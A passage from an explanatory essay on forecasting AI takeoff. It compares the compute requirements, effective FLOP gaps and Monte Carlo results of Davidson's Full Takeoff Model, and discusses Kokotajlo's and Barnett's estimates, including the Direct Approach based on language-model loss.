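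To estimate how much compute it takes to improve within one kind of task, Davidson compares GPT-2 with GPT-3, which used about 300 times as much effective compute. He guesses that going from 20% of language tasks to all of them would take two improvements of that size, or about 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). In the board game Go, the step from an intermediate amateur to the best player in the world took only 1 to 3 OOMs.

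Comparing brain sizes gives a narrower gap. Studies suggest that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. If a model ten times larger needs 100 times as much training compute, the gap is 2 OOMs. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a weak correlation. The reviewer also pointed out that people with larger brains don't learn from more data, which would reduce the estimate to 1 OOM.

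Partial automation may save little time. Suppose an AI system can write a good presentation, but only from a plan in a particular format. Producing that plan may take a person as long as writing the presentation. If most jobs are like this, AI may automate little until it can do nearly the whole job, and the levels for 20% and 100% automation would be close together.

### Why the reviewer would not take an average

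The reviewer thought several of these items measured the wrong thing. The gap runs from the tasks that are easiest for AI to those that are hardest. Progress from a weak Go player to a strong one covers only one task, and AI had already surpassed the best human Go players when it could barely begin some other jobs.

Brain comparisons have a similar problem because they put intelligence on one scale. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. Software can be excellent at some tasks and useless at others, so it may automate 20% of tasks long before it can do them all. Davidson notes that we may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, using methods that bring us nowhere near automating everything.

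The reviewer therefore read the brain comparisons, and the spread between benchmarks, as lower bounds. Averaging lower bounds is a mistake. If one clue shows that a journey takes at least two hours and another shows that it takes at least five, the journey takes at least five hours, and the average of 3.5 is too low. Some of the bounds might even need to be added together. If the hardest language task lies 4 OOMs above the easiest, and learning by trial and error adds another 4, the full gap could exceed 8 OOMs.

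This objection is partly convincing. Without the low estimates from brains, the evidence from AI suggests a gap of 5 OOMs or more. But the difficulty of automating part of a job isn't a lower bound, and it is still a reason to expect a narrower gap. The requirement also sets an upper limit on any lower bound. The reviewer concluded that if a model like the FTM applies, takeoff could be slower than the FTM forecasts, but personally thought new algorithmic tricks might well bring full automation much sooner.

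### How a lower requirement shortens takeoff

A lower requirement leaves less room for a gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson judged that even AI trained with 1e27 effective FLOP could not do 20% of tasks. If that is right, the gap could be up to 9 orders of magnitude (OOMs) with a requirement of 1e36, but only up to 4 with a requirement of 1e31. His best guess for the gap also shrinks, from 5 or 6 OOMs if the requirement is at least 1e38 to 2 or 3 if it is 1e30.

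A low requirement also means takeoff starts while the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so a company can enlarge its run without waiting for more chips. Drew Lohn, a researcher at the think tank CSET, estimated for the *Takeoff speeds report* that the world's graphics chips could perform 2e28 to 4e28 FLOP a year. Davidson thought one run could realistically use about a tenth of global computing, but the largest run in 2022 had used only about 2e24 FLOP. That left 3 to 4 OOMs of room to grow. He expected this to shrink to 1 or 2 OOMs by 2030, because spending on the largest run would grow faster than the supply of chips.

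With a requirement of 1e31 effective FLOP and a gap of 3 OOMs, takeoff starts at 1e28, when AI can do 20% of tasks. Davidson expected training runs of that size before 2030, when there might still be up to 3 OOMs of room to scale them up. With a requirement of 1e36 and a gap of 4 OOMs, takeoff starts at 1e32, well after 2030, when he expected no more than 2 OOMs of room.

In his simple calculation without AI research, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the largest run's share of chips is rising, and by 0.4 after the share reaches its cap. If the share can rise by 1 OOM, a 4-OOM gap takes 7.5 years to cross, because the share reaches its cap partway through and the remaining growth comes at the slower rate. If the share can rise by 3 OOMs, the same gap takes 5.7 years. A 2-OOM gap takes 2.9 years in both cases, because it is crossed before the share reaches its cap.

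The share of chips used for the largest training run could also rise much faster than this. Davidson describes one company buying most of a chipmaker's output for a year and using it to make the largest run 100 times bigger, which alone would cross a 2-OOM gap. Such a jump would be impossible if earlier runs already used a large share of the chips, so scaling up early, while AI is still weak, would remove one cause of a very sudden takeoff.

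### Why a narrower gap can delay full automation

A narrower gap shortens takeoff but can also delay full automation. The reviewer found this so counterintuitive that they asked for a reminder wherever it came up.

If the requirement for full automation stays fixed at 1e36 FLOP, a narrower gap between 20% and full automation means that 20% automation takes more compute. AI then starts to help with research later, and effective compute grows at the slower, human pace for more years.

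In a simple example, effective compute starts at 1e27 FLOP and grows by 0.4 OOMs a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, then by 1 OOM a year.

| Requirement | Gap | Years to 20% of tasks | Takeoff duration | Years to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 4 OOMs | 12.5 | 4 years | 16.5 |
| 1e36 | 2 OOMs | 17.5 | 2 years | 19.5 |
| 1e34 | 2 OOMs | 12.5 | 2 years | 14.5 |

Narrowing the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 by raising its lower end halves the length of the takeoff but delays full automation by three years. In the last row, the gap narrows because the requirement is lower, and full automation comes two years sooner. A forecaster who narrows the gap therefore has to decide whether the evidence suggests that the hardest tasks are easier than expected, which brings full automation forward, or that the easiest tasks are harder than expected, which delays it.

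Davidson also concluded that full automation would probably come after 2060 only if the requirement is high and the gap is narrow. If the gap is wide, AI that falls far short of the requirement can still speed up research enough to reach it.

The FTM's schedule exaggerates this effect because it stretches or shrinks the levels below 20% along with the gap. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1e38 FLOP instead of 1e36 but leaves the 20% level at 1e32. The gap widens to 6 OOMs, and the level for 5% of tasks falls from 4e30 to about 7e29, so wake-up comes earlier even though the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. There is no obvious reason why email should be easier to automate if science is harder, so it helps to check the levels below 20% after changing the gap.

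### Trading training compute for thinking time

The requirement described so far is for a trained system that works at an ordinary speed and gives its first answer. Developers can often get better results from the same system by letting it think for longer or make several attempts. In one of Davidson's examples, OpenAI had a model generate 100 solutions to each maths problem and then picked the best. This helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

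If the requirement is high, there should be plenty of computing power to replace software researchers with AI. Davidson assumes that an AI system able to do any cognitive task needs about 1e16 FLOP per second to run. A training run of 1e36 FLOP over four months, or about 1e7 seconds, uses computers that perform 1e29 FLOP per second. Those computers could then run about 10 trillion copies of the system, far more than needed to replace the tens of thousands of people who do advanced software research.

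Developers could use that surplus before they reach 1e36. Suppose they have trained a system with only 1e34 FLOP, but have enough computers to run 100 billion copies of the full 1e36 system. They could run the weaker system instead and give it much more time to think. This would use the computers inefficiently, and might produce only as much work as 1 billion full systems. But that is still an enormous amount of research, and developers would get it with 2 OOMs less training compute than the full system requires.

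Davidson estimates that this trade could lower the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, and possibly more. A requirement of 1e36 would fall to between 1e33 and 1e35, and his best-guess date would come about five years sooner. The version of the FTM that the reviewer read had the trade switched off. The reviewer thought the main forecast should include it because developers were very likely to use it, though the reviewer's own theoretical analysis put the saving at no more than about 3 OOMs.

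Extra thinking helps most where somebody can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Finding out which of 100 business plans was best, by contrast, may take years. The saving could therefore be large in AI research, where a quick experiment often shows whether an idea works, and much smaller for the last tasks that full automation requires.

A low requirement also leaves fewer spare computers. If the training run takes 1e31 FLOP in four months and the system still needs 1e16 FLOP per second, the same computers can run only 100 million copies. Those are ample for research but too few to replace billions of workers, so full automation might have to wait for more chips. Cotra's short-horizon anchor fits this case because it has a low requirement, but its system needs as much compute to run as those in her longer-horizon anchors.

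## 2023: One model run with two distributions

In a single run of the FTM with Davidson's best guess for every input, including a requirement of 1e36 FLOP, AI reaches full automation in 2044 after a takeoff of about five years. Many of those inputs could be wrong by a large factor, so Davidson also used a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, each with a new random draw of the inputs. He then repeated the analysis with a lower distribution for the requirement. Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, says nothing else changed, so comparing the two analyses shows how much the requirement matters when the other inputs are also uncertain.

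### How the inputs vary

For each input, Davidson chose a best guess, a "conservative" value and an "aggressive" one. Each draw has a 50% chance of falling between the conservative value and the best guess, and otherwise falls between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half the draw is log-uniform, so a value between 10 and 100 is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. For example, if the effective FLOP gap could range from 1 to 8 OOMs around a best guess of 4, half the draws would spread evenly from 1 to 4 OOMs and the other half from 4 to 8. The only exception is the requirement, which has its own distribution.

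Under this method, no draw can fall outside the chosen range. In the instructions for the published code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the conservative and aggressive values are instead the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, so one draw in ten would fall outside the range. The two accounts may come from different versions of the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* also gives a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, compared with 2043 and 2.9 years in Davidson's report.

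Davidson assumed a strong correlation between the growth of investment in different areas of AI, such as chips and software research, and a medium correlation between the requirement and the gap. If the hardest tasks need some kind of training that takes a lot of compute, it is more likely that AI could do the easiest 20% with far less. He also assumed a medium correlation between a low requirement and fast growth in investment, because spending is easier to multiply when it starts from a small base.

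Correlations make extreme results more common. Suppose hardware and software each add either 0.2 or 0.6 OOMs a year to effective compute, with equal probability. If both add 0.2, the total is 0.4 OOMs a year, and crossing 4 OOMs takes ten years. This happens in a quarter of cases if the two are independent and in half if they always move together. Davidson thinks he probably overestimated the correlations, although the limited ranges make extreme results less common.

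### What "aggressive" refers to

Davidson calls an input value "aggressive" if it makes takeoff faster. A low requirement is aggressive, and it also makes full automation arrive earlier. A narrow gap is aggressive too, but it delays full automation if the requirement stays fixed, as in the simple example from the previous section.

A run with every input at its aggressive value is therefore not the run with the earliest date. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to clear evidence of danger but, for a given requirement, more years to prepare before AGI arrives. Terms such as "shorter takeoff" and "earlier automation" avoid confusing the two effects. "Aggressive requirement distribution" is unambiguous, since lowering the requirement normally both shortens takeoff and makes automation arrive earlier.

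### Rejecting impossible combinations

Some random draws implied that AI could already do far more than it did when Davidson ran the model. If a draw implied that AI could readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research at the start, the program kept the compute requirement and redrew the other inputs.

This rule mostly removes wide gaps. Suppose the requirement is 1e31 FLOP and the gap is 5 OOMs. With the FTM's fixed proportions, AI could do 5% of tasks at about 1.6e24 FLOP. The largest run of 2022 used slightly more than that, so the program would reject the draw. If the requirement is 1e36 FLOP and the gap is the same, AI could do 5% of tasks at about 1.6e29 FLOP, and the draw is allowed. By the same calculation, the widest allowed gap is about 4.5 OOMs for a requirement of 1e31 FLOP and 8 OOMs for 1e36. The rule reduced the median gap in Davidson's main analysis from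 4 OOMs to 3.3.

The program does not redraw the compute requirement because Cotra had already lowered the probability of small requirements to reflect the absence of transformative AI in 2020. Redrawing the requirement as well would count the same evidence twice, according to the notes published by Open Philanthropy.

The correlations may make the gap too wide in the low-requirement analysis. The code correlates inputs by rank, meaning by each draw's position within its own distribution. In the high-requirement analysis, 1e31 is an unusually low draw and tends to come with a narrow gap. In the low-requirement analysis it is a middling draw, so it would tend to come with a middling gap of about 4 OOMs if the correlations are the same. Davidson's own best guess was only 2 or 3 OOMs for a requirement of 1e30. The rejection rule removes the widest gaps, but many of the rest may still be wider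 than he would have chosen, which would make the simulated takeoffs somewhat too long.

### The two requirement distributions

For the high-requirement analysis, Davidson started with Cotra's distribution and added 1 OOM throughout, because full automation is a harder target than transformative AI. He also reduced the probability that training needs more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. If the other anchors share the extra 6 percentage points in proportion to their weights, this reduction lowers the median slightly, to about the 47th percentile of Cotra's mixture before the OOM is added. The final median is about 1e36 FLOP.

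Davidson ran the second analysis because some people thought his median was too high. Its distribution has a median of about 1e31 FLOP, about 5 OOMs below that of the high-requirement distribution, and its lower tail must also be narrower. Going by Cotra's anchors, roughly a tenth of the high-requirement distribution lies below 1e31 FLOP. Shifting the whole distribution down by 5 OOMs would put that tenth below 1e26 FLOP, and developers have since used more than that to train Grok 4.

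### The results

The 10th percentile is the date by which a tenth of the runs had reached full automation.

| Result | High-requirement distribution | Low-requirement distribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date of full automation** | | | |
| 1st percentile | 2025.7 | 2024.8 | 0.9 years |
| 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 2.6 years |
| 20th percentile | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 4.1 years |
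| 50th percentile | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 9.6 years |
| 80th percentile | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 26.2 years |
| 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | At least 45 years |
| **Takeoff duration, whole economy** | | | |
| 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 50th percentile | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 6.4 years |
| **Takeoff duration, AI research** | | | |
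| 10th percentile | 1.6 years | 1.7 years | −0.1 years |
| 50th percentile | 4.3 years | 3.7 years | 0.6 years |
| 90th percentile | 14.6 years | 9.1 years | 5.5 years |

Lowering the requirement by 5 OOMs brings the median date forward by nearly ten years. Davidson's model with the high-requirement distribution gives a median ten years earlier than Cotra's model. The lower requirement therefore shifts the median about as much as all of Davidson's changes to the model combined, including adding AI's contribution to its own development.

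### Why the latest dates move most

Lowering the requirement makes the 10th percentile 2.6 years earlier and the 80th 26 years earlier. The difference is partly because a similar percentage cut saves more years when the wait is longer. Counting from the start of 2023, the wait shrinks by 39% at the 10th percentile (from 6.6 years), 47% at the median and 55% at the 80th percentile (from 47 years).

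Growth rates explain much of this pattern. The earliest dates tend to come from runs with low requirements and fast growth, and the latest from runs with high requirements and slow growth. Lowering the requirement by 5 OOMs brings the date forward by two and a half years if effective compute grows by 2 OOMs a year, but by 25 years if it grows by 0.2 OOMs a year.

Growth rates also change greatly within a single run. Davidson reports doubling times for hardware, algorithms and world output at different points before full automation.

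| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar doubles every | Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | World output doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

These are medians, calculated separately for each quantity, so a row doesn't describe any one run. But they give a rough idea of the speeds. Ten years before full automation, better chips and algorithms together add about 0.2 OOMs a year to effective compute. One year before, they add about 2.5. (The doubling times for world output are probably too short, because the FTM assumes companies deploy AI as soon as they can.)

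Raising the requirement mostly lengthens the period before takeoff. AI has to reach a higher level before it can do much research, and until then progress depends on people and company spending. The two median takeoff lengths differ by only 1.2 years, compared with 9.6 years for the median dates.

A lower compute requirement can't bring the early forecasts forward by much, because the 10th percentile in the high-requirement analysis is already 2029.6, less than seven years after the start of 2023. The two distributions are also probably closest together at their lower ends, because neither can put much probability on requirements that existing training runs have nearly reached. In the low-requirement analysis, full automation arrived before 2027 in about a tenth of the runs, but it had not happened by December 2026.

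### Why takeoff shortens

In the whole economy, the lower requirement shortens the median takeoff by about 40%. It leaves less room for a wide gap and lets takeoff begin while the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives a chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year of about 15% with the high-requirement distribution and 30% with the low-requirement one. Davidson says most of these short takeoffs combine a narrow gap with plenty of room to use more chips, and some also start with AI already doing much of the research.

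The requirement may affect takeoff more than the table shows, because the durations cover only runs that reach full automation before 2100. In the high-requirement analysis, 11% of runs don't reach it by then, and many of these would probably have had long takeoffs. The low-requirement analysis leaves out fewer runs, since its 90th percentile for the date of full automation is 2054.

Even with the high-requirement distribution, the median takeoff is shorter than the five years in Davidson's best-guess scenario. Reducing the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 shortens it to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortens it further, to about three years, because AI may already be doing most of that research when it can do only 20% of the economy's tasks.

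Davidson's median takeoff is 4.3 years when measured within AI research and 2.9 years when measured across the whole economy. The research figure is longer because research may be easier to automate. If so, AI reaches 20% of research tasks before it reaches 20% of tasks in the economy, and the measurement starts earlier, while progress is still slow.

The lower requirement has a weaker effect on takeoff in research, and at the 10th percentile takeoff becomes slightly longer. A shortage of computing power may be the reason. Davidson warns that if the requirement is below 1e28 FLOP, developers may not be able to run enough AI systems to speed up research much, even though AI would be capable of doing the research. Such low requirements should be more common in the low-requirement analysis.

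### Three requirements without random draws

Davidson also compared the FTM with Biological Anchors at three fixed requirements, keeping the other inputs at his best guesses except for the gap.

| Requirement (2020 algorithms) | Effective FLOP gap | Date in Biological Anchors | Date in the FTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

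In the FTM, each extra OOM delays full automation by about two years throughout the table. The Monte Carlo medians give nearly the same figure, 1.9 years per OOM (9.6 years divided by 5 OOMs). In Biological Anchors, an extra OOM adds about 2.3 years between the first two rows and four years between the last two. By the 2050s, spending in Cotra's model has reached its ceiling, and AI doesn't speed up the remaining progress.

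Davidson attributes about six years of the difference between the models to AI's help with research and economic growth. Another two years come from faster growth in spending on the largest run. Other changes push dates later, so these effects don't add up exactly to the differences in the table.

The Biological Anchors dates are for transformative AI, while the FTM dates are for full automation, which Davidson assumes needs 1 OOM more compute. If Biological Anchors used the full-automation requirement in each row, its dates would be roughly two to four years later. In the middle row, the FTM date would then be about eight to ten years earlier than the Biological Anchors date, instead of six.

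The gap also widens from 3 OOMs to 6 down the table, so the dates don't isolate the effect of the requirement. The starting point and growth rates from the previous section's simple example give a rough estimate of how much this matters. With Davidson's changing gaps, the three requirements take 10.5, 16.5 and 21 years to reach. With a constant gap of 4 OOMs, they take 9, 16.5 and 24 years. Holding the gap constant therefore increases the time between reaching the lowest and highest requirements from 10.5 years to 15.

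Davidson's table suits someone who learns that automating science takes an extremely large amount of training compute. That person might raise the requirement and widen the gap together, because the finding isn't evidence about email or bookkeeping. The gap has to stay constant to show the effect of the requirement alone.

### Which input matters most

To compare the inputs, Davidson and Epoch AI moved one at a time from its conservative value to its aggressive value and kept the others at their best guesses. Davidson ranks the most important inputs for takeoff speed as follows:

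1. The compute requirement.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel. Ten researchers working for ten years achieve more than 100 working for one year, because later work can build on earlier results.
4. The returns to software research (*r* in the previous section).
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How severely the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
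7. How far extra thinking time can reduce the training compute needed for full automation.

According to Epoch AI's instructions, the analysis ranks inputs by how much takeoff length changes between their conservative and aggressive values. The order could be different for the date of full automation. An input can rank highly because the model is very sensitive to it or because Davidson was very unsure of its value, which widens its range. The wide range of the compute requirement helps it rank highly, since its plausible values span far more orders of magnitude than those of most other inputs.

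Epoch AI called this a "superficial" sensitivity analysis when it announced the model. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer explains that changing one input at a time can mislead because an input's effect may depend on the values of the others. The analysis measures that effect only with the other inputs at their best-guess values.

In the years-to-go formula, raising the requirement from 1e31 to 1e36 FLOP added 4.6 years with fast growth and 12.6 years with slow growth. The requirement would therefore look much less important in an analysis whose best guess was fast growth than in one whose best guess was slow growth. A forecaster who is unsure about growth could not learn from either analysis how much the requirement matters overall.

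Changing one input can also create an implausible combination. With a requirement of 1e28 FLOP and the gap still at its best guess of 4 OOMs, AI could do 20% of all tasks with only 1e24 FLOP, which developers had already exceeded by 2022. The Monte Carlo analysis would reject such a draw.

The reviewer suggests measuring the average effect of each input over all possible values of the others. If the two growth rates in the example are equally likely, the higher requirement has an average effect of 8.6 years. The reviewer would also measure interactions between pairs of inputs. The interaction here is large, because the higher requirement adds eight more years under slow growth than under fast growth. *Sensitivity Analysis*, an online text on these methods, likewise recommends varying inputs across their whole ranges unless a model is known to be linear. The FTM is far from linear, since AI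 speeds up the research that produces better AI.

The reviewer also suggests calculating the correlation between each input and the results across all the Monte Carlo runs. This needs no new simulations, but it doesn't isolate each input's causal effect. Runs with low requirements also tend to have narrow gaps and fast investment growth, so the correlation for the requirement would include some of the effects of those inputs. The reviewer would apply the same method to pairs of inputs.

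Davidson's two Monte Carlo analyses come close to the first of these suggestions. They compare two requirement distributions while the other inputs vary over their ranges, so the 9.6-year difference in the median date doesn't depend on one set of best guesses. The comparison is imperfect because the rejection rule removes more wide gaps when requirements are low. But it is better evidence of the requirement's importance than the requirement's place at the top of the ranking, and it covers dates, which the ranking does not. Neither the comparison nor the ranking settles whether the requirement matters more than the gap, which the reviewer considered probably the most important input.

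### What stays the same in every run

All 10,000 runs use the same equations, so their spread reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not about the model. To account for this, Davidson added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mainly because AI might make a sudden jump that the FTM can't represent. He also expected takeoff to last about 30% longer in general, since companies need time to collect data, deploy AI and move workers to new tasks.

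After these adjustments, his median takeoff was still about three years, but his 10th percentile fell from 0.8 years to 0.3 and his 90th rose from 12.5 years to 20. His estimate of the chance of a takeoff under one year still depended on the compute requirement. It was about 25% with his usual requirement and about 40% with a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP.

The reviewer wanted to test the equations as well as vary the inputs. They compared the project to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. They proposed starting the FTM in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years of AI, although Davidson had probably chosen some inputs to fit that period. They also proposed weighting tasks by their economic value in 2000 or 2010 to see whether the forecast changed much. Finally, they suggested identifying the model's earliest surprising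 predictions, perhaps for around 2027, so that people could learn fairly soon whether to trust its later ones.

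## 2023 and 2024: Arguments for higher and lower requirements

Davidson's medians of 1e31 and 1e36 FLOP lead to very different dates, so a forecaster needs reasons to prefer one end of the range. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI in 2023, used a requirement of about 3e29 FLOP, below even Davidson's lower median. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, based his estimate of about 1e32 FLOP on the behaviour of language models. Other researchers expected long tasks, scarce feedback and physical work to keep the requirement high.

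### Kokotajlo's 3e29 FLOP

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagined that a fairy made every computer a trillion times faster in 2016. DeepMind could then train its StarCraft program with 1e35 FLOP instead of 1e23, and OpenAI could do the same with GPT-3. He asked how likely it was that someone in that world would build transformative AI with the ideas of 2020. A person who answers 80% puts 80% of their requirement distribution below 1e35 FLOP.

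Kokotajlo also asked whether 6 extra OOMs would be much less likely to work than 12. Six OOMs above GPT-3 is 1e29, close to his median. One critic objected that such numbers sound large but don't show what the compute would make possible. Kokotajlo replied that a trillion meant nothing to him either, and that his case rested on how steadily AI had improved with scale. He accepted that this improvement might level off for reasons nobody yet understood.

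*AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, November 2023) compared forecasts of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The median was four years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra, and 40 for Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI.

Kokotajlo's requirement was a few OOMs below Cotra's because he gave less weight to the size of the brain and doubted that most training needs long tasks. He imagined training on 100 trillion short data points, each a prediction of the next moment, and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days). If a short data point lasts one second, the short data points total 1e14 seconds and the long tasks at most the same, so adding the long tasks at most doubles the compute. If every data point lasted a million seconds, the compute would be a million times larger. Nobody had measured how few long tasks would be enough, but the example shows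 how Kokotajlo could accept that long tasks matter and still expect a low requirement.

GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP to train, so four more orders of magnitude would be about 2e29 FLOP. Kokotajlo thought that less than this would produce a system able to work as a remote engineer at OpenAI and think ten times as fast as a person. He expected algorithms to improve about ten times faster with such engineers.

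Cotra thought 4 orders of magnitude was about right for the engineer, because she had repeatedly overestimated how quickly impressive demonstrations would turn into valuable products. She also doubted that a system that seemed to do an engineer's work would immediately speed up research tenfold. Kokotajlo attributed the slow arrival of products to the time it takes to fix small problems and find customers. He thought this added a few years to the date but hardly changed the training compute required.

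An automated engineer still can't do every cognitive task. Kokotajlo's argument most strongly supports the claim that about 1e29 FLOP could automate much of AI research, and that better algorithms would then make full automation possible. It gives less support to the claim that 3e29 FLOP would be enough for full automation with 2020 algorithms.

### His settings in the FTM

When Davidson released the FTM, Kokotajlo ran it with his own figures. He lowered the requirement from 1e36 to 3e29 FLOP, narrowed the gap from 4 OOMs to 2, and raised the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5. In this simulation, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress becomes explosive in mid-2028.

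The narrower gap follows from the lower requirement. With a 4-OOM gap, AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks at 3e25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's training run. With a 2-OOM gap, it would need 3e27 FLOP. The higher software returns are a separate change, made because Kokotajlo thought Davidson's original estimate of 2.5 fitted the evidence better than the halved one.

A comment on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the post in which Barnett introduced his method, shows that the effect of the compute requirement depends heavily on the assumed software returns. The commenter entered requirements of 1e30 and 1e35 FLOP in the FTM. With Davidson's setting for software returns, the resulting dates were about 2029 and 2044, a difference of 15 years. With Kokotajlo's setting of 2.5, they were 2027 and 2033, a difference of six years.

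Kokotajlo's 3e29 also came from Cotra's framework, which concerns transformative AI rather than full automation. Adding the extra order of magnitude that Davidson uses for full automation would raise the figure to 3e30, still below the low-requirement median.

In a later review of *AI Timelines*, one reader judged Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 somewhat too aggressive, but progress substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario. This is evidence for a lower requirement than Erdil's, though faster growth in compute or algorithms would also have sped up progress.

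### Barnett's method: from prediction error to a judge

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed the Direct Approach, a way to estimate the requirement without any comparison to the brain. It calculates how much compute a language model needs before an expert can't tell its writing from a person's, even over a long text.

A language model reads text in tokens, each about three quarters of a word, and predicts every token from the ones before it. Its loss measures how much the real next token surprises it on average. Even a perfect predictor would sometimes be surprised, because writers have real choices about what to say next. The loss therefore has two parts:

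loss = unpredictability of the text + gap between the model and ideal prediction

Statisticians call the gap the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* is the true probability of a token and *q* is the model's, the gap is the average of log(*p*/*q*) over human text. It is also the average evidence each token gives a judge trying to work out whether a person or the model wrote the text.

Suppose an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities, starts at 50% and stops reading at 90% confidence. That means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. The judge stops on the right side nine times in ten and on the wrong side once, so the average evidence at the end is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. This gives:

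tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ 1.76 / gap per token

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* describes the same relationship: halving the gap doubles the time the judge needs.

A human expert needs much more text than an ideal judge does. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the expert needs a constant multiple of the ideal judge's amount, and they call this multiple the slowdown. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model, had a gap of about 0.25 per token according to its own scaling law, so an ideal judge would need about seven tokens to identify it. With a slowdown of 50, a human expert would need about 350 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

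### From a length of text to an amount of compute

The next step is to work out how much compute it takes to shrink the gap. DeepMind's experiments with Chinchilla and smaller models suggest this formula:

gap = *A* / parameters^0.34 + *B* / training tokens^0.28

*A* and *B* are constants. If developers split their compute optimally between model size and data, the gap falls as compute to the power −0.154. Ten times as much compute shrinks the gap by 30%. Halving the gap takes about 90 times as much compute, and a tenfold reduction takes 6.5 OOMs more.

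Barnett and Besiroglu chose scientific papers as the test, since AI that could do research would probably transform the economy. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* puts a typical paper at about 5,600 tokens but allows for anything from 2,000 to 222,000, with a middle value of about 20,000. Going from Chinchilla's 350 tokens to 20,000 requires shrinking the gap by a factor of 57, which takes about 11.4 orders of magnitude more compute. Chinchilla's training run used about 6e23 FLOP, so the requirement is roughly 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

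The same calculation with other values gives very different answers:

| Length the model must sustain | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 50 | Slowdown of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens | 1e36 FLOP | 3e31 FLOP | 1e27 FLOP |
| 20,000 tokens | 4e39 FLOP | 1e35 FLOP | 3e30 FLOP |

Changing the slowdown by a factor of five shifts the requirement by about 4.6 OOMs, nearly the difference between Davidson's two medians. Yet Epoch AI's staff chose the slowdown by an internal poll. The median answer was 53, and the 15th to 85th percentile range was about 10 to 290. They chose the length in a similar way.

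Barnett and Besiroglu suggested measuring the slowdown directly. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. Researchers would then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number the ideal judge would need. They also suggested checking the required length by applying the method to games such as chess and Go, where the compute needed for human-level play is already known. The method's main advantage over the biological anchors is that an experiment could remove several OOMs of uncertainty.

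As a rougher check, Barnett reasoned that if Chinchilla could stay coherent for the length of a tweet but not for a short blog post, the slowdown should be between 10 and 50. From this kind of reasoning he took about 1e40 FLOP as a hard upper bound on the compute for transformative AI and gave a central range of 1e30 to 1e35. He still thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

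### From an upper bound to a best guess

The method gives an upper bound because an AI system can be competent without resembling a person. A Go program can beat every human player and still make moves that no human would. Developers who want an AI that does good science don't need it to imitate a human scientist perfectly, and may find a way to train it with less compute.

Epoch AI's interactive model accounts for this by multiplying each estimate's distance in OOMs from 1e25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time, by 5/7, a fraction chosen by judgement. An estimate of 1e35 FLOP is 10 OOMs above that point, so it moves to 7.1 OOMs above it, or about 1e32 FLOP.

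Barnett arrived at a similar figure in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a May 2023 essay. His distribution for transformative AI was centred near 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOMs. If the distribution is log-normal, about two thirds of the probability lies between 1e29 and 1e35 FLOP.

One commenter thought even this was too high, arguing that imitation is an inefficient way to train a capable system. They expected about 4 OOMs beyond GPT-4 to be enough, the size of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Barnett replied that better algorithms should count too, and that if the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was worth 3 effective OOMs, then 1e32 was only about 2.3 such steps beyond GPT-4.

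### Is matching human text the right test?

There is good reason to think the test demands too much, because people can do science despite being far worse than language models at predicting the next token. Much of the remaining gap may come from things that have little to do with competence, such as which of two synonyms a writer prefers. A model that has to match all of these will need more compute than one that only has to give correct answers.

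But the test could also be too easy. A scientific paper reports an experiment without showing most of the work that went into it. Barnett assumed that only a process that performs every step of research could produce genuinely good papers. A judge who sees only the text can't check whether anyone ran the experiment, so a model might learn to write convincing results long before it can obtain real ones.

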